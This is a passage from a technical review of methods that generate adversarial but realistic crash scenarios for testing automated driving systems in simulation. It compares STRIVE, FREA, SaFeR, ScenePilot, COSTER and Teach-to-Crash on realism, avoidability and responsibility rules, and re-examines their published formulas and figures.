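In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues built STRIVE to attack a planner. They use "planner" to mean everything in the ADS except perception, which they assume works perfectly.

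They first trained a traffic model on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, which they cut into eight-second scenes. The model receives a map and the first two seconds of every vehicle's movement, and predicts the next six. It represents each way a vehicle could continue as a latent vector, a list of 32 numbers. One part of the model estimates how likely each vector is in the given situation. Another part turns the vector into accelerations and then, using simple equations for how a car turns, into a path, so even an unlikely vector produces a path that obeys those equations.

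The search takes place in the latent space, which contains all possible lists. STRIVE finds the lists that reproduce a recorded scene and leaves the first two seconds unchanged. It then adjusts the lists of all the NPC vehicles in small steps to reduce this total:

L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

L_adv falls as another vehicle gets closer to the ego vehicle. It gives the most weight to the vehicle and moment with the smallest distance, so nobody has to choose an attacker in advance. L_prior rises as the movements become less likely under the traffic model, and L_init rises as they differ more from the recorded scene. L_coll penalises NPC vehicles that hit each other or leave the drivable area.

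The planner reacts to each change in the traffic, but STRIVE treats it as a black box and cannot calculate those reactions from the planner's internal workings. It instead imitates the planner within the traffic model and corrects the imitation by running the real planner. With a simple planner and ten vehicles, a search took six to seven minutes.

The term that keeps the driving humanlike is:

L_prior = −(1/N) Σ γ_i log p(z_i)

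Here N is the number of NPC vehicles, z_i is the list for vehicle i, and p(z_i) is its likelihood under the traffic model. The weight γ_i is close to 1 for vehicles far from a crash and close to 0 for the likely attacker. In practice it ranges from 0.005 to 1, according to the 2021 preprint. STRIVE thus holds bystanders to human driving up to 200 times as strictly as the attacker, even though the method is meant to make attacks humanlike. Rempe and colleagues explain that their recordings contain no collisions, so a vehicle held closely to the model had difficulty causing one.

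Besides the traffic model, the method has a handwritten rule against ramming, of the kind other developers put in their rewards. According to the preprint, L_adv ignores any vehicle behind the ego vehicle, to discourage "malicious collisions from behind".

After a crash, STRIVE runs a second search. It keeps the other vehicles on their paths and looks for a path for the ego vehicle that avoids a collision and is likely under the traffic model. If it finds none, it discards the scenario. This search can use all six seconds of the other vehicles' movements, whereas a driver has to respond to each movement as it happens. A solution therefore shows that a safe path existed, but not that a driver could have found it in time.

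### What STRIVE achieved in 2022

Rempe and colleagues tested a planner that followed handwritten rules and could not change lanes. It crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and in 27.4% of the altered ones. STRIVE found a safe path for 86.8% of these crashes. They also attacked a planner that only replayed the recorded drive. It crashed in 43.7% of scenes, and STRIVE found a safe path for 82.4% of those crashes.

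To find out whether the traffic model helped, they built a second attacker without one, in the spirit of AdvSim. They compared the two in scenes where both caused a crash with the replayed car:

| | Without traffic model | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacker left the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
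| Crashes with a safe path | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The traffic model seems to have made the attacks gentler and more often avoidable, even though it constrained the attacker only weakly. Part of the difference may come from how the attacker was chosen, since the rival method had to use one vehicle chosen in advance, while STRIVE could use whichever was best placed.

These crash rates are weak evidence of how a current ADS would perform. Head-on crashes were the most common type, probably because one planner could not change lanes and the other could not react at all. The attempt to improve the rule-based planner is of more lasting interest. Tuning it on both attacks and ordinary scenes cut its crash rate in held-out attacks from 68.6% to 51.4%. However, the planner then drove too aggressively in ordinary scenes, which raised its crash rate there from 4.6% to 6.0%. Using a separate set of parameters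 for dangerous moments brought the rate in ordinary scenes back to 4.6%, with a rate of 54.3% in the attacks.

Later generators keep the idea but use different traffic models. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) uses a diffusion model that stays fixed during the attack, and *SaFeR* picks the attacker's movements only from those its model rates as probable. The difficulty that led Rempe's team to loosen their constraint remains. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) calls it a recurring tension because attackers that only pursue crashes drive unrealistically, while requiring strict realism can make attackers ineffective.

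### Paying the attacker to drive like a human

A developer can also put the human driving model into the reward. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, using recordings from an American motorway and from a junction. They trained two neural networks against each other, one to drive a simulated car and the other to distinguish its driving from the recorded driving. When the second could no longer do so, the first served as the model of a human driver.

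The attacker's reward at each time step is:

R = R_adv + 0.02 × R_nat

R_adv is the share of the original distance to the ego vehicle that the attacker has closed, plus 1 if it hits the ego vehicle or minus 1 if it hits anyone else. R_nat runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the attacker chooses its acceleration and steering with the same probabilities as the human model. An attacker that has halved the distance receives 0.5 points per step for closing in and at most 0.02 for driving like a human.

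Even this small payment made a difference. Hao and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations and compared their attacker with one trained on R_adv alone. The first column shows the same vehicle in ordinary simulated traffic:

| | Ordinary traffic | R_adv alone | With human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the ego vehicle | – | 62.84% | 42.17% |
| Collisions with other vehicles | – | 9.09% | 5.79% |
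| Lane changes | – | 2,155 | 2,109 |
| Acceleration, m/s² | −3.09 to 2.08 | −6.69 to 10.58 | −4.94 to 6.25 |
| Steering, radians | −0.73 to 0.72 | −3.38 to 3.15 | −1.64 to 1.58 |

The paper's text says that the purely adversarial attacker made "45 times more" lane changes, but its counts show 46 more, or about 2%. So although the human model made the attacker's controls less violent, it hardly reduced how often the attacker changed lanes. The paper does not report how much room the ego vehicle had after each change.

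The improved attacker still drove quite differently from humans, with ranges of acceleration and steering more than twice as wide as in ordinary traffic. At 6.25 metres per second squared, a car reaches 100 km/h from rest in under four and a half seconds. If the steering figures are front-wheel angles, the wheels sometimes turned more than 90 degrees, which no ordinary car can do.

The 44% "efficiency gain" in the abstract refers to a weighted sum of the attack and naturalness rewards, not to speed. Hao and colleagues report a sum 44% higher than the baseline's on the motorway and 1% higher at the junction. They do not state the weights, and no single pair of weights reproduces all four published sums. With equal weights, the published rewards give a gain of 43% on the motorway and a loss of 12% at the junction.

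### Which crashes look wrong

Hao and colleagues also sorted the crashes by type. They used a clustering program to group the crashes by the two vehicles' relative position, speed and steering, then labelled the groups with ten predefined types. They call three types counter-intuitive: impacts from behind at extremely high speed, T-shaped crashes (one car's front hits the other's side), and rear-to-rear crashes. The purely adversarial attacker produced such crashes, but the attacker with the human model produced none.

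This fits the other results, but the labels describe how the cars collided, not how they were driven. A rear-to-rear crash between two moving cars is hard to explain. A T-shaped crash is strange on a motorway, where most of the published figures come from, but it can happen at a junction when a driver runs a red light, so a generator should still produce some there.

### How researchers measure realism

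The simplest measures check whether the attacker stays on the road and keeps its acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) within the normal range for cars and drivers. *Learning from Risk* (2025) combines a movement's smoothness and its likelihood under a learned model into one realism score. A single score is convenient, but a very smooth path can score well even if it is very unlikely.

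Other measures compare a whole set of simulated driving with a set of real driving. *AnchorDrive* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance. For two equally long lists of values, such as accelerations, one sorts both lists, pairs the values in order and averages the absolute differences. If the real accelerations are 0, 1 and 2 and the simulated ones are 0, 1 and 5, the distance is 1. Sorting discards the order of events, so an attacker can score as well as a human driver even if it brakes at moments when a human wouldn't.

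A late cut-in can pass all these checks. In the motorway example, the NPC vehicle could hold a steady 25 metres per second and take five seconds to change lanes, as many drivers do. Its speed, acceleration and jerk would all be ordinary even if it entered the ego vehicle's lane with a gap of only 3 metres. Only a measure that relates the two vehicles to each other would show that the gap is unusual.

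The choice of real driving for comparison also matters. Emergency braking looks abnormal compared with ordinary traffic, although it is normal in an emergency. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) therefore includes about 500 real dangerous episodes in its data and sets aside a fifth of them for evaluation. This makes the comparison fairer, but about 100 episodes cannot cover many kinds of danger.

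Some researchers ask a language model whether a driving scenario is realistic. *Reality Bites* (2024) took 64 scenarios from DeepScenario, a public collection of simulated driving, and made small changes to them. The researchers replayed all 512 resulting scenarios to check that they still looked realistic, then asked language models to judge them. Wu, Lu and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism of Driving Scenarios* (2025). GPT-5 gave the expected answer 61.27% of the time, compared with 73.64% for Mistral Small 3.2 and 79.73% for Llama 4 Maverick.

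These percentages do not show which model is the best judge. The expected answer was always "realistic", so a model that gave it every time would have scored 100%. A useful test would include scenarios that people had found unrealistic. The expected answers are also correct only if the DeepScenario scenarios are realistic, and the main argument for that is that their generator applied realism constraints and used real weather data.

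### Simulated crashes beside California's crash reports

In *Synthetic vs. Real* (2025), Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi tested DeepScenario's realism more directly by comparing 1,049 of its collisions, all involving Apollo, with 282 real ones. Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the 282 were those from April 2018 to June 2023 in which the car was driving itself. The team could extract only five attributes from both sources: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

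| | California DMV | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Dry road | 94.0% | 50.8% |
| No unusual road conditions | 96.8% | 100% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Broadside (front into side) | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Head-on collision | 3.5% | 0.9% |

The first four rows mostly reflect DeepScenario's settings. Its designers ran the simulator about equally often in sun and rain, and about equally often by day and night. They made the road wet whenever it rained and included no roadworks or potholes.

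Sideswipes were twice as common in DeepScenario as on the road. Its searches rewarded short times to collision, small distances or jerk. The first two kinds of objective can lead an attacker to drive into the ego vehicle's side, which could explain the excess. The excess is only weak evidence for this explanation, because the two sets of crashes also differ in their software and roads, and the label "sideswipe" does not specify which car moved into the other.

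Song and colleagues then measured how close each simulated crash came to a real one by coding the five attributes as binary strings and calculating the distance between the strings. Of DeepScenario's 24 distinct combinations of attributes, 17 exactly matched one in the California reports, and the other seven were not far from one. The researchers conclude that the simulated crashes are similar to real ones, although the proportions differ.

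That is too generous, because the coding leaves out speeds, gaps and manoeuvres. Suppose one ego vehicle hits a car that cut in a metre ahead, and another fails to brake for a queue it detected ten seconds earlier. Both crashes would be coded as a rear-end collision on a clear, dry day, so the calculated distance between the two crashes would be zero. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they had few attributes, and recommend that future comparisons include the vehicles' movements, relative positions and manoeuvres.

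They also recommend that developers simulate a wider range of conditions, such as snow and roadworks, and check the simulator itself before relying on it. DeepScenario's first author told them that its simulator could throw a vehicle into the air after a collision. They want companies to publish how much testing they do in each condition, since crash counts alone are hard to interpret. For example, rain fell on 18.6% of days in San Francisco but was present in only 5% of the reported crashes, which might mean that rain is harmless or that the companies kept their cars off the road when it rained.

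They also recommend letting the distribution of real crashes inform the simulated one. This makes sense for estimating how often an ADS will crash, but less sense for finding its faults. California's reports contain only one collision with a pedestrian, so a developer who matched that proportion would hardly test for pedestrians.

### Realistic attacks that no driver could avoid

California's records include 49 sideswipes, so requiring attackers to drive like people cannot exclude all side attacks. Humanlike driving also doesn't guarantee that the ego vehicle can escape. Even with the traffic model, STRIVE's second search found no safe path for 13% of the rule-based planner's crashes. Rempe and colleagues found the highest share of these cases among crashes from behind, which they attribute largely to careless following drivers.

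Models of ordinary traffic contain little information about how people crash. nuScenes has no collisions, and Hao and colleagues left out any run that ended in one when they collected examples of human driving. A model trained on such data will rate a driver who falls asleep and drifts across the line as very unlikely, and will rate a car that swerves in a way no human would similarly, because the data include neither. When a developer loosens the constraint so that the attacker can crash, both become possible.

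More recordings of real emergencies would help, but they are scarce. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* supplements its 500 recordings with about 10,000 simulated dangerous scenarios, so much of what its model learns about danger comes from another simulator. AdvScene, by Wu and colleagues, doesn't loosen the constraint because it leaves all the driving to ordinary models, but those models must also respond to situations that are rare in their training data.

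Limiting the attacker to humanlike driving is still worthwhile. It rules out attacks that require impossible steering and makes faults found in the simulator more likely to matter on the road. It does not rule out late cut-ins at normal speed, because people do drive like that.

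## Making sure the tested car could have avoided the collision

Even a humanlike attacker can make a collision unavoidable, so a developer can also limit the attacker to situations in which the tested car can still avoid one. STRIVE first searches for a crash, then looks for a way the tested car could have avoided it. Some newer programs instead check at every step of the attack whether the car can still avoid a collision, so that the attacker learns to stop before it no longer can.

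### The largest feasible region

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, took this idea from safe reinforcement learning, where a program has to learn a task without breaking a safety constraint. They start with the state of the traffic at one moment, meaning the positions, headings and speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicles around it. A function h gives each state a score, which is negative if the ego vehicle is clear of all other vehicles and positive if it touches or almost touches one. The value of a state s is:

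V*(s) = min over π of [max over t of h(s_t)]

Here π is a policy for driving the ego vehicle, and s_t is the state t steps after s. The maximum gives the worst moment of the drive under a policy, and the minimum over policies selects the one whose worst moment is least bad. The largest feasible region is the set of all states where V*(s) ≤ 0, which means at least one policy keeps the ego vehicle safe. From any state outside this region, every policy ends in a collision.

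Suppose that in the motorway example the attacker has moved in front of the ego vehicle and holds a constant speed. If the ego vehicle can brake at 4 metres per second squared but has no free lane beside it, the region contains every gap above AuthSim's danger distance of 3.1 metres. With a free lane, the region would also include some shorter gaps, because the ego vehicle could steer as well as brake.

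The region is called the "largest" because any one ADS can stay safe from only some of these states. A developer who estimated the region by running only the ADS under test would get a smaller one, and would then classify crashes caused by that system's own mistakes as unavoidable.

### Learning the region from recorded driving

For two cars in one lane, the edge of the region can be calculated by hand. A busy junction has far too many possible states and policies for that, so FREA estimates V* with a neural network. The network is trained on 300,000 interactions recorded in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Two driving programs supplied 100,000 each in ordinary traffic. The other 100,000 came from one of these programs, Expert, driving among unrestrained attackers. The score h is −1 if the nearest vehicle is more than 10 centimetres away and 18 otherwise.

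One network, Q, estimates the value of taking a particular action in a state. A second network, V, should equal the lowest Q among the possible actions. Training approximates this by penalising V nine times as heavily for being above Q as for being below it, so V settles near the Q of the best action in the recordings. V may therefore be positive even when a swerve would have saved the car, if no recorded driver tried that swerve.

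The choice of 18 also affects the learned region, although under the exact definition any positive number would produce the same one. This is because Q averages over what happened next in the recordings. If an action leads to an immediate collision in one case out of 19 and to safety in the other 18, its average score is about zero, which puts it on the edge of the region. The learned edge may therefore be closer to a 5% chance of a crash than to the point where no policy can avoid one.

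Chen and colleagues chose the number by trial, following a rule of thumb that the average value should be close to zero. They admit that the region changes with such settings, which they attribute to limited data. In their plots, the unavoidable region grows with the ego vehicle's speed, as it should, but they don't compare its learned boundary with a calculated one, even for two cars in one lane.

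### How FREA restrains the attacker

FREA's attacker earns points for approaching a place on the ego vehicle's planned route, and 15 more for getting within 2 metres of it. It loses 15 for hitting another NPC vehicle and gets nothing for hitting the ego vehicle.

At each step, the training program checks whether the ego vehicle was inside the region before and after the attacker's action. If it was, the program adjusts the attacker's policy towards higher reward. Otherwise, it adjusts the policy towards actions that make the ego vehicle's situation less hopeless. (The printed formula has a plus sign where this requires a minus. As printed, it would encourage the attacker to make the situation worse.)

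This differs from a penalty, which an attacker may find worth paying. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained another attacker that lost up to one point per step while the ego vehicle was outside the region, but could still collect the 15 points. They also tested an attacker with no restraint and KING, an older generator that optimises vehicle paths directly. Expert drove the ego vehicle through junctions in two of CARLA's towns:

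| Attacker | Collision rate, Town05 | Collision rate, Town02 | Distance when escape was lost, Town05 | Distance when escape was lost, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.67% | – | 7.54 m | – |
| No restraint | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.57 m | 12.40 m |
| Fixed penalty | 11.25% | 24.29% | 9.13 m | 9.16 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.71% | 6.25 m | 4.94 m |

The last two columns give the distance between the attacker and the ego vehicle when the ego vehicle first left the region before a crash. A shorter distance suggests that the crash remained avoidable for longer.

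These results don't show how many crashes were unavoidable. Before any crash, the ego vehicle leaves the region in which it can still avoid a collision, even if it does so through its own mistake. The comparison also favours FREA, because FREA's attacker trained on the same region that is used to judge when the ego vehicle could no longer escape.

The evidence on near misses is even more limited. Chen and colleagues measured time to collision and post-encroachment time (the time between one vehicle leaving a point and the other reaching it), but published only curves, with no counts. The curves show more near misses with FREA than in ordinary traffic, about as many as with the fixed penalty, and fewer than with the unrestrained attacker.

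FREA's attackers still cause many collisions when the tested driver is weaker than the one with the 5% collision rate. A controller trained in ordinary traffic crashed in 39% of runs in Town05 and 79% in Town02 against them, compared with 11% and 39% without them. FREA's attacks can therefore distinguish good drivers from bad ones, which a test full of unavoidable crashes could not do.

Training such a controller against FREA reduced its collision rate against FREA's attackers only modestly, from 39% to 31% in Town05 and from 79% to 73% in Town02. Training it against the unrestrained attacker reduced the rate to 36% in Town05 and made no difference in Town02.

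The attackers' own driving could still be bizarre. FREA gives them no map, and in the published failures one crosses a solid yellow line and another misses the ego vehicle, then reverses towards it to try again.

### Choosing among probable movements

*SaFeR*, from March 2026, combines the feasible region with a limit to humanlike driving. It divides the attacker's driving into "tokens", each pairing one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates. Twice a second, a traffic model ranks all 3,969 tokens by how likely a human driver is to choose them, and the program keeps the top 20. Among those that leave the ego vehicle inside the region, it picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the ego vehicle. If none of the 20 leaves the ego vehicle inside the region, it picks the one with the lowest V.

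The researchers tested each generator on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data. They first had the ego vehicle repeat its recorded path, to see how often the attack caused a crash. Then they let DiffusionPlanner, a driving program that can react, take over and counted how often it survived:

| Generator | Crashes on the recorded path | Survived by DiffusionPlanner |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
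| SaFeR without the region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence so far that a learned region helps keep collisions avoidable. In tests where a program actually drove the car, adding the region raised the survival rate by 34 percentage points, while the crash rate fell by less than 7. On 1,000 scenes from nuPlan, another collection of recorded drives, the full version reached 75.7% and 80.1%.

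However, DiffusionPlanner also supplied a third of the 300,000 interactions from which SaFeR learned its region. The region may therefore fit the escapes that DiffusionPlanner tends to make, and another driver might crash more often. When DiffusionPlanner crashes, the test also doesn't show whether the crash was unavoidable or DiffusionPlanner made a mistake, which a developer testing it would want to know.

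Limiting the attacker to probable tokens has a large effect by itself. The crash rate on the recorded path was 20.3% with the top 10 tokens and 80.5% with the top 100, but with the top 100 the attacker's speeds and accelerations were much less like those of human drivers.

A more basic weakness is that SaFeR's safety score depends only on the distance between the ego vehicle and the attacker. A swerve into an occupied lane could count as an escape, because hitting a third vehicle doesn't affect the score. FREA's score covers all nearby vehicles, but when there are several attackers, FREA assesses the threat from each one separately. It could therefore treat a collision as avoidable even if each attacker blocks the escape that the other leaves open.

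### Avoidable crashes that the tested system fails to avoid

Ruan, Wang and colleagues object in *ScenePilot* (May 2026) that FREA's region depends on the controller. This is a reasonable criticism of FREA's estimate of the region, which is learned from two driving programs, but not of the definition, which covers every possible policy. ScenePilot instead calculates the physical limit with a formula and separately learns how likely the ADS is to crash. It looks for scenarios that are physically solvable but that the ADS fails.

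The formula begins with the gap that the rear car needs if both cars brake as hard as they can:

d = max[ v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f), (v_r − v_f)²/(2(b_r − b_f)) ]

Here v is speed, b is maximum deceleration, and r and f stand for the rear and front cars. The first term compares the two cars' stopping distances. The second matters when the rear car brakes harder, because the gap can then be smallest while both cars are still moving. ScenePilot also accounts for how far the ego vehicle could move sideways before contact. It combines these factors into a feasibility score, which is negative if no braking or steering could prevent the crash.

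The result depends heavily on how hard the cars are assumed to brake. Ruan and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle can brake at 3 metres per second squared and the attacker at 4. In the motorway example, the ego vehicle then needs a gap of 71.9 metres if braking is its only option. If it could brake at 8, it would need only 3.1 metres against the same attacker. Assuming weak brakes excludes many crashes that no car could avoid, but it also excludes crashes that a normal car should avoid easily.

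The printed formula for the full score also seems to be missing something. As written, it makes the score negative for any vehicle straight ahead in the same lane, however far away, because it divides a sideways shortfall of about 2 metres by a minimum of 0.3 metres. The program presumably treats such vehicles differently, but the paper doesn't explain how.

The second part of ScenePilot is a small neural network that estimates the risk of a crash from six numbers describing the encounter. After a collision, training pulls the estimate towards 1. At other times, it pulls the estimate towards a value slightly below the next step's estimate, so that high estimates spread back from the crash to the moments before it.

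A "shield" then selects the attacker's training goal at each step. If the feasibility score is below a threshold at that step or the next, the program adjusts the attacker's policy to raise the score. Otherwise, it adjusts the policy to raise the risk. Ruan and colleagues apply the shield step by step because an average over a whole run could hide a few steps with very low scores. The shield only affects training and does not block the attacker's actions.

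During training, the threshold rises in stages from 0 to 0.35, and then the cycle repeats. The ego vehicle crashed in 37.6% of runs with thresholds up to 0.1 and in 7% with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.35. At 0.35 it no longer crashed, so its failures were close to the calculated physical limit.

The main results come from SafeBench, a set of eight standard traffic situations in CARLA. ScenePilot's scenarios caused crashes in 89.3% of runs, averaged over three ego-vehicle controllers. ChatScene, which uses a language model to write scenarios as code, came second with 83.1%. Ruan and colleagues kept only the ten most dangerous runs for each route, so 89.3% isn't the success rate of a typical attack.

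The three controllers were also poor opponents. Each received only four inputs: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning speed, and whether there was a vehicle in front. They could not detect a car alongside or measure the gap to the one ahead. In a separate test of 100 left turns across oncoming traffic, more capable systems crashed much less often:

| System driving the ego vehicle | Crashes with KING | Crashes with ScenePilot |
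|---|---|---|
| CARLA Autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | 4% | 16% |
| Three simple controllers (average) | 59% | 75% |

Autopilot got through 89 of ScenePilot's 100 left turns, so a collision was avoidable in at least those 89. It may sometimes have avoided one only because it reached the junction at a different time from the attacker. Autopilot's result is still stronger evidence of avoidability than the paper's own comparison with ChatScene, which relies on ScenePilot's feasibility score.

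Training on ScenePilot's scenarios also cut one controller's collision rate from 85.4% to 7.2% on routes it hadn't trained on, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's scenarios. The controller trained on ScenePilot's scenarios collided far less often during lane changes than the one trained on ChatScene's (12.5% against 55%), but more often when an obstacle appeared on a straight road (20% against 5%). Ruan and colleagues saved several versions of the controller during training and reported the one with the fewest collisions. They seem to have chosen it using the test scenes, in which case the absolute rates are probably too low for both methods.

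### Building a scenario backwards from the crash

Another way to get a plausible crash is to choose the crash first and then work out how the vehicles got there. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, September 2026) presents COSTER, which adds a new vehicle to a recorded scene. COSTER uses a model of ordinary traffic to predict where vehicles are likely to be near the ego vehicle and how fast they would be going. It sets the crash at the moment when those speeds vary most, on the grounds that varied speeds go with a higher risk of collision. Then it places the new vehicle in the most likely spot and slides it until it touches the ego vehicle.

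From there, a second model generates the new vehicle's path backwards in half-second steps, accounting for the surrounding traffic at each step. COSTER generates many such paths, groups similar ones, and adjusts a representative path for each group so that a real vehicle could follow it.

Kim and Choi compared COSTER with two programs that redirect a vehicle already in the scene (CAT and SEAL) and with Adv-BMT, which also works backwards but places the new vehicle at random:

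| Generator | Scenes that yielded a crash scenario | Attacker left the road |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| SEAL | 8.7% | 19.1% |
| Adv-BMT | 61.2% | 62.3% |
| COSTER | 74.1% | 10.2% |

Most of the improvement over Adv-BMT comes from where COSTER places the attacking vehicle. When Kim and Choi combined COSTER's starting point with Adv-BMT's path model, the attacking vehicles left the road in 19.4% of cases. With a random starting point and COSTER's path model, they did so in 51.8%.

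COSTER checks only that a vehicle could drive the new vehicle's path, not whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. This is a concern because DiffusionPlanner survived only 32.4% of Adv-BMT's scenarios in SaFeR's experiment. COSTER's more sensible placement may help, but Kim and Choi did not test whether it does.

COSTER's training results are some indirect evidence that the tested car could have avoided most of its crashes, since a controller would probably learn less from unavoidable ones. A controller trained on COSTER's scenarios crashed in 22% of difficult recorded scenes, compared with 32% for one trained on unaltered recordings. Training on Adv-BMT's scenarios raised the rate to 38%. COSTER's best result used five versions of each crash, but with one version the rate was 24%.

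### A simple stopping test

A developer can also label crashes as avoidable afterwards, with no learned region at all. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, do this for scenarios written by two language models. One model writes instructions for two NPC vehicles, and the other suggests a new direction when the search stops making progress. Their test examines the last two seconds before the collision. The crash counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than:

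d_stop = v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, 6.5 metres per second squared is its assumed deceleration, and 1.5 metres is a safety margin. At 30 metres per second, the stopping distance is 69.2 + 1.5, or about 71 metres.

That is the right distance for a stationary obstacle, but a vehicle that cuts in is usually moving. In the motorway example, the ego vehicle only has to slow down by 5 metres per second to match the attacker's speed. At the same braking rate, this uses up 1.9 metres of the gap, or 3.4 metres with the margin. Even if the attacker also brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared until it stops, 22.7 metres is enough for an ego vehicle that reacts instantly.

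The test can label one cut-in unavoidable and another that is harder to avoid avoidable. Suppose there is no free space to the side, and "clear distance" means the distance to the next vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane. If an attacker cuts in 12 metres ahead and holds its speed, and the ADS does nothing, the crash comes 2.4 seconds later. The attacker is less than 71 metres ahead throughout the last two seconds, so the test labels the crash unavoidable, although gentle braking would have prevented it. If the attacker instead cuts in 3 metres ahead, the crash comes after 0.6 seconds. The lane was still empty two seconds before impact, so the test labels this crash avoidable.

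The rule about free space has a similar fault, because it does not account for how long the ego vehicle needs to move sideways. An empty lane satisfies the rule even if the first sign of danger comes a tenth of a second before impact.

Ghazal and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic with parameters they chose themselves, and say that it can't replace a proper analysis of which states the ego vehicle could reach. Their results support this caution:

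| Generator | Avoidable at 60 mph | Avoidable at 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |

Slowing the ego vehicle by a fifth more than tripled ChatScene's share of avoidable crashes and left PAFOT's unchanged. The stopping distance falls from about 57 to 37 metres at the lower speed, so many more crashes could be counted as avoidable without being much easier to avoid. The slower car may also have had different kinds of crash. Teach-to-Crash's headline figure of 60% is the average of two very different results, and at the lower speed its lead over ChatScene is less than two percentage points.

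### Escapes that only a perfect driver would find

The largest feasible region avoids these mistakes in principle, because it takes account of how all the vehicles move. But it includes every situation in which some policy could prevent the crash, even if that policy has to react instantly and brake perfectly. In the motorway example, such a policy can avoid a crash at any gap above the 3.1 metres calculated earlier, but a driver who takes one second to react needs 8.1 metres. A cut-in at 4 metres is therefore inside the region, although no human driver could be expected to avoid the crash.

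The attacker will seek out these cases. A perfect version of SaFeR would aim for a gap just above 3.1 metres. Like the gaps in AuthSim's boundary region, that is too short for the test to distinguish between the quick and slow systems compared earlier.

A developer could move the edge outwards to allow for reaction time. ScenePilot's threshold does something similar, but a score of 0.35 doesn't correspond to a specific number of seconds. It would be clearer to replace the perfect policy with a reference driver, as Xiao and colleagues do when they assign responsibility.

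The other weakness is the data. Two thirds of the interactions used to estimate FREA's region come from ordinary traffic, where vehicles seldom come close to an unavoidable collision. The network therefore has the fewest examples near the edge of the region, where accuracy matters most. If it underestimates the danger, the attacker can learn to cause unavoidable crashes that the program treats as avoidable. If it overestimates the danger, the attacker will avoid situations that might have revealed a real fault in the ADS, and the developer will never see them.

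Developers can catch some errors of the first kind by running each crash scenario again with several different drivers in the ego vehicle. If one avoids the collision by braking or steering in response to the attack, the crash was avoidable. If they all crash, the collision may have been unavoidable, or the drivers may share a weakness. Errors of the second kind are harder to find because there is no crash to examine.

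## Deciding who is responsible for a simulated collision

Rerunning a crash with another driver in the ego vehicle can show that the crash was avoidable. An avoidable crash should not necessarily count against the ADS, because nobody expects an ADS to find every escape that a perfect driver could. Developers have used four kinds of rule to decide which crashes count, based on which vehicle struck the other, which one broke a traffic rule, which one breached a safe distance, or whether a careful human driver would have avoided the crash.

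The motorway example provides three crashes on which to try these rules. The ego vehicle drives at 30 metres per second, and the attacker starts ahead of it in the next lane at 25. In the side attack, the attacker waits until the ego vehicle draws level, matches its speed and steers into its doors. In the very short cut-in, the attacker moves in front at a gap of 5 metres and holds its speed. In the fair cut-in, it does the same at 10 metres. Suppose the ADS reacts too slowly each time and the ego vehicle crashes. The rules then point to these culprits:

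| Rule | Side attack | Cut-in at 5 m | Cut-in at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who struck whom | Attacker | Ego vehicle | Ego vehicle |
| Who broke a traffic rule | Attacker | Attacker | Probably the attacker |
| Who breached the safe distance | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| Would a reference driver have avoided it? | No, so not the ADS | Usually not, so not the ADS | Yes, so the ADS |

Only the reference driver clearly separates the two cut-ins, although a developer learns far more from the one at 10 metres.

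### Legal blame and test evidence

A crash can reveal a fault in the ADS even if a court would mostly blame the other driver, as in the earlier example of a lane change without a signal. The fair cut-in is another such case, because an ADS that cannot slow by 5 metres per second in about two seconds needs fixing. Conversely, a court that presumes the rear driver is at fault might blame the ego vehicle after the very short cut-in, even though a more alert ADS might also have crashed.

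Safety standards also differ in whether they consider legal fault. The Scottish Law Commission, in its work on automated vehicles, listed "as safe as a competent and careful driver" and "as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident" as separate options. An ADS could meet the second standard even if it hit every car that cut in illegally.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Such a system must not cause foreseeable and preventable collisions. It must also avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, whoever created the danger.

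### Three rules that look at the vehicles' conduct

The simplest rule is to blame the vehicle that ran into the other. Yang and colleagues used it to count AuthSim's "valid" collisions, although they wanted collisions for which the ego vehicle was primarily responsible. The rule requires no information about traffic law or reaction times. It works well for the side attack, but it doesn't distinguish a cut-in 1 metre ahead of the ego vehicle from one 30 metres ahead.

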